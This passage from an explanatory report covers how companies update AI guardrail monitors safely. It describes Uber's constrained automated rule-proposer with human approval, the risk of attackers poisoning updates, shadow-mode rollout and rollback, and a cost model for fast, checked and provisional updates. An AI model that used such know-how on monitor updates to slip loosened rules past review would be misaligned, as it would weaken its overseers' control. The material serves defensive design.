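In Uber's system, an automated proposer analyzes the guardrail's errors and suggests changes to its lists of permitted and forbidden requests. It can edit only a new draft, and it cannot change the labels of the test examples, approve its own proposal or alter the rules in use. A person who did not make the proposal must approve every version before it goes live.

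An attacker who misleads the proposer still has to get the change past tests and a reviewer that the proposer does not control. A stronger model also labels real traffic without seeing the guardrail's decisions, so the guardrail's existing errors do not influence the new labels. People check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

Pal and colleagues report that the system blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages in production and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. They did not test it against poisoning, and their study excludes planted instructions and attacks on an agent's memory. The system's approval rules are sensible, but no one has measured how many poisoned updates they would stop.

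Human approval is affordable if there are few proposals. A 30-minute review at $60 an hour costs $30, while a rule that needlessly blocks 1,280 sessions a day at $1 each costs $1,280 a day. But if each of the fleet's 1,079 daily alarms produced a proposal, reviewing them all would cost more than $32,000 a day, and reviewers might start approving them by habit. The company would have to combine proposals with the same cause before review.

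### Rolling back a bad update

Some bad updates will pass every check, so a company also needs a way to undo them. Uber's system saves each approved version as a fixed snapshot. A new version first runs in shadow mode, where it evaluates a sample of real traffic without affecting users, and then takes effect on limited traffic. If a problem appears, the company can stop the rollout or restore the previous snapshot.

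Shadow mode could reveal the membership problem quickly. In a random sample of 1,000 fleet sessions, a rule that blocked 64% of membership changes would cause about 13 additional refusals, all of the same kind. Someone would still have to judge whether these refusals were errors, because an improved monitor's decisions would also differ from its predecessor's.

Rollback can discard good updates along with bad ones. If a company updates its monitor every week and discovers a bad rule after three weeks, restoring the version from before the rule also removes everything useful the monitor has learned since. If the monitor stores its rules separately, the company can delete just the bad one instead.

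### Fast and slow updates

Checks take time, during which a new attack may continue to succeed. Let L be the daily loss from the new attack and t the number of days before the update takes effect. Let q be the probability that the update is bad, B the daily cost of a bad update, m the number of days it stays active, and k the cost of the checks. The expected cost is

L × t + q × B × m + k

In an example with invented numbers, a fast update takes half a day and has a 10% chance of being bad. A checked update takes three days, costs $100 more and has a 2% chance of being bad. In either case, a bad update stays active for ten days. A third option is to apply the fast update provisionally and remove it on the third day if it fails the checks.

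| Daily loss from the attack | Daily cost of a bad update | Fast | Checked | Provisional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1,280 | $3,780 | $15,356 | $3,112 |
| $5,000 | $64,000 | $66,500 | $27,900 | $28,200 |
| $100 | $1,280 | $1,330 | $656 | $662 |

The fast update is much better than the checked one when the attack causes large losses and needless blocks cost little. The checked update is better if each of the 1,280 blocks costs $50 instead of $1, or if the attack does little damage. With an attack that costs $5,000 a day, waiting for the checks is worthwhile only if a bad update would cost more than about $15,750 a day. The provisional update is the best option or close to it in all three cases.

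The comparison leaves out the time needed to rewrite an update that fails its checks, so it somewhat overstates how good the checked and provisional options are. It also treats q as fixed, although attackers may supply more bad data once they learn that a company updates its monitor quickly. But checks can take less than three days. Sangfor's SESG completes most rounds in about 16 hours, including human confirmation.

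A reasonable policy is to let new restrictions take effect provisionally, but to hold back any update that removes a restriction or widens an exception until it has passed every check. A company can usually reverse a needless block, but it may be unable to undo a harmful action that gets through in the first few hours after an update loosens the monitor.
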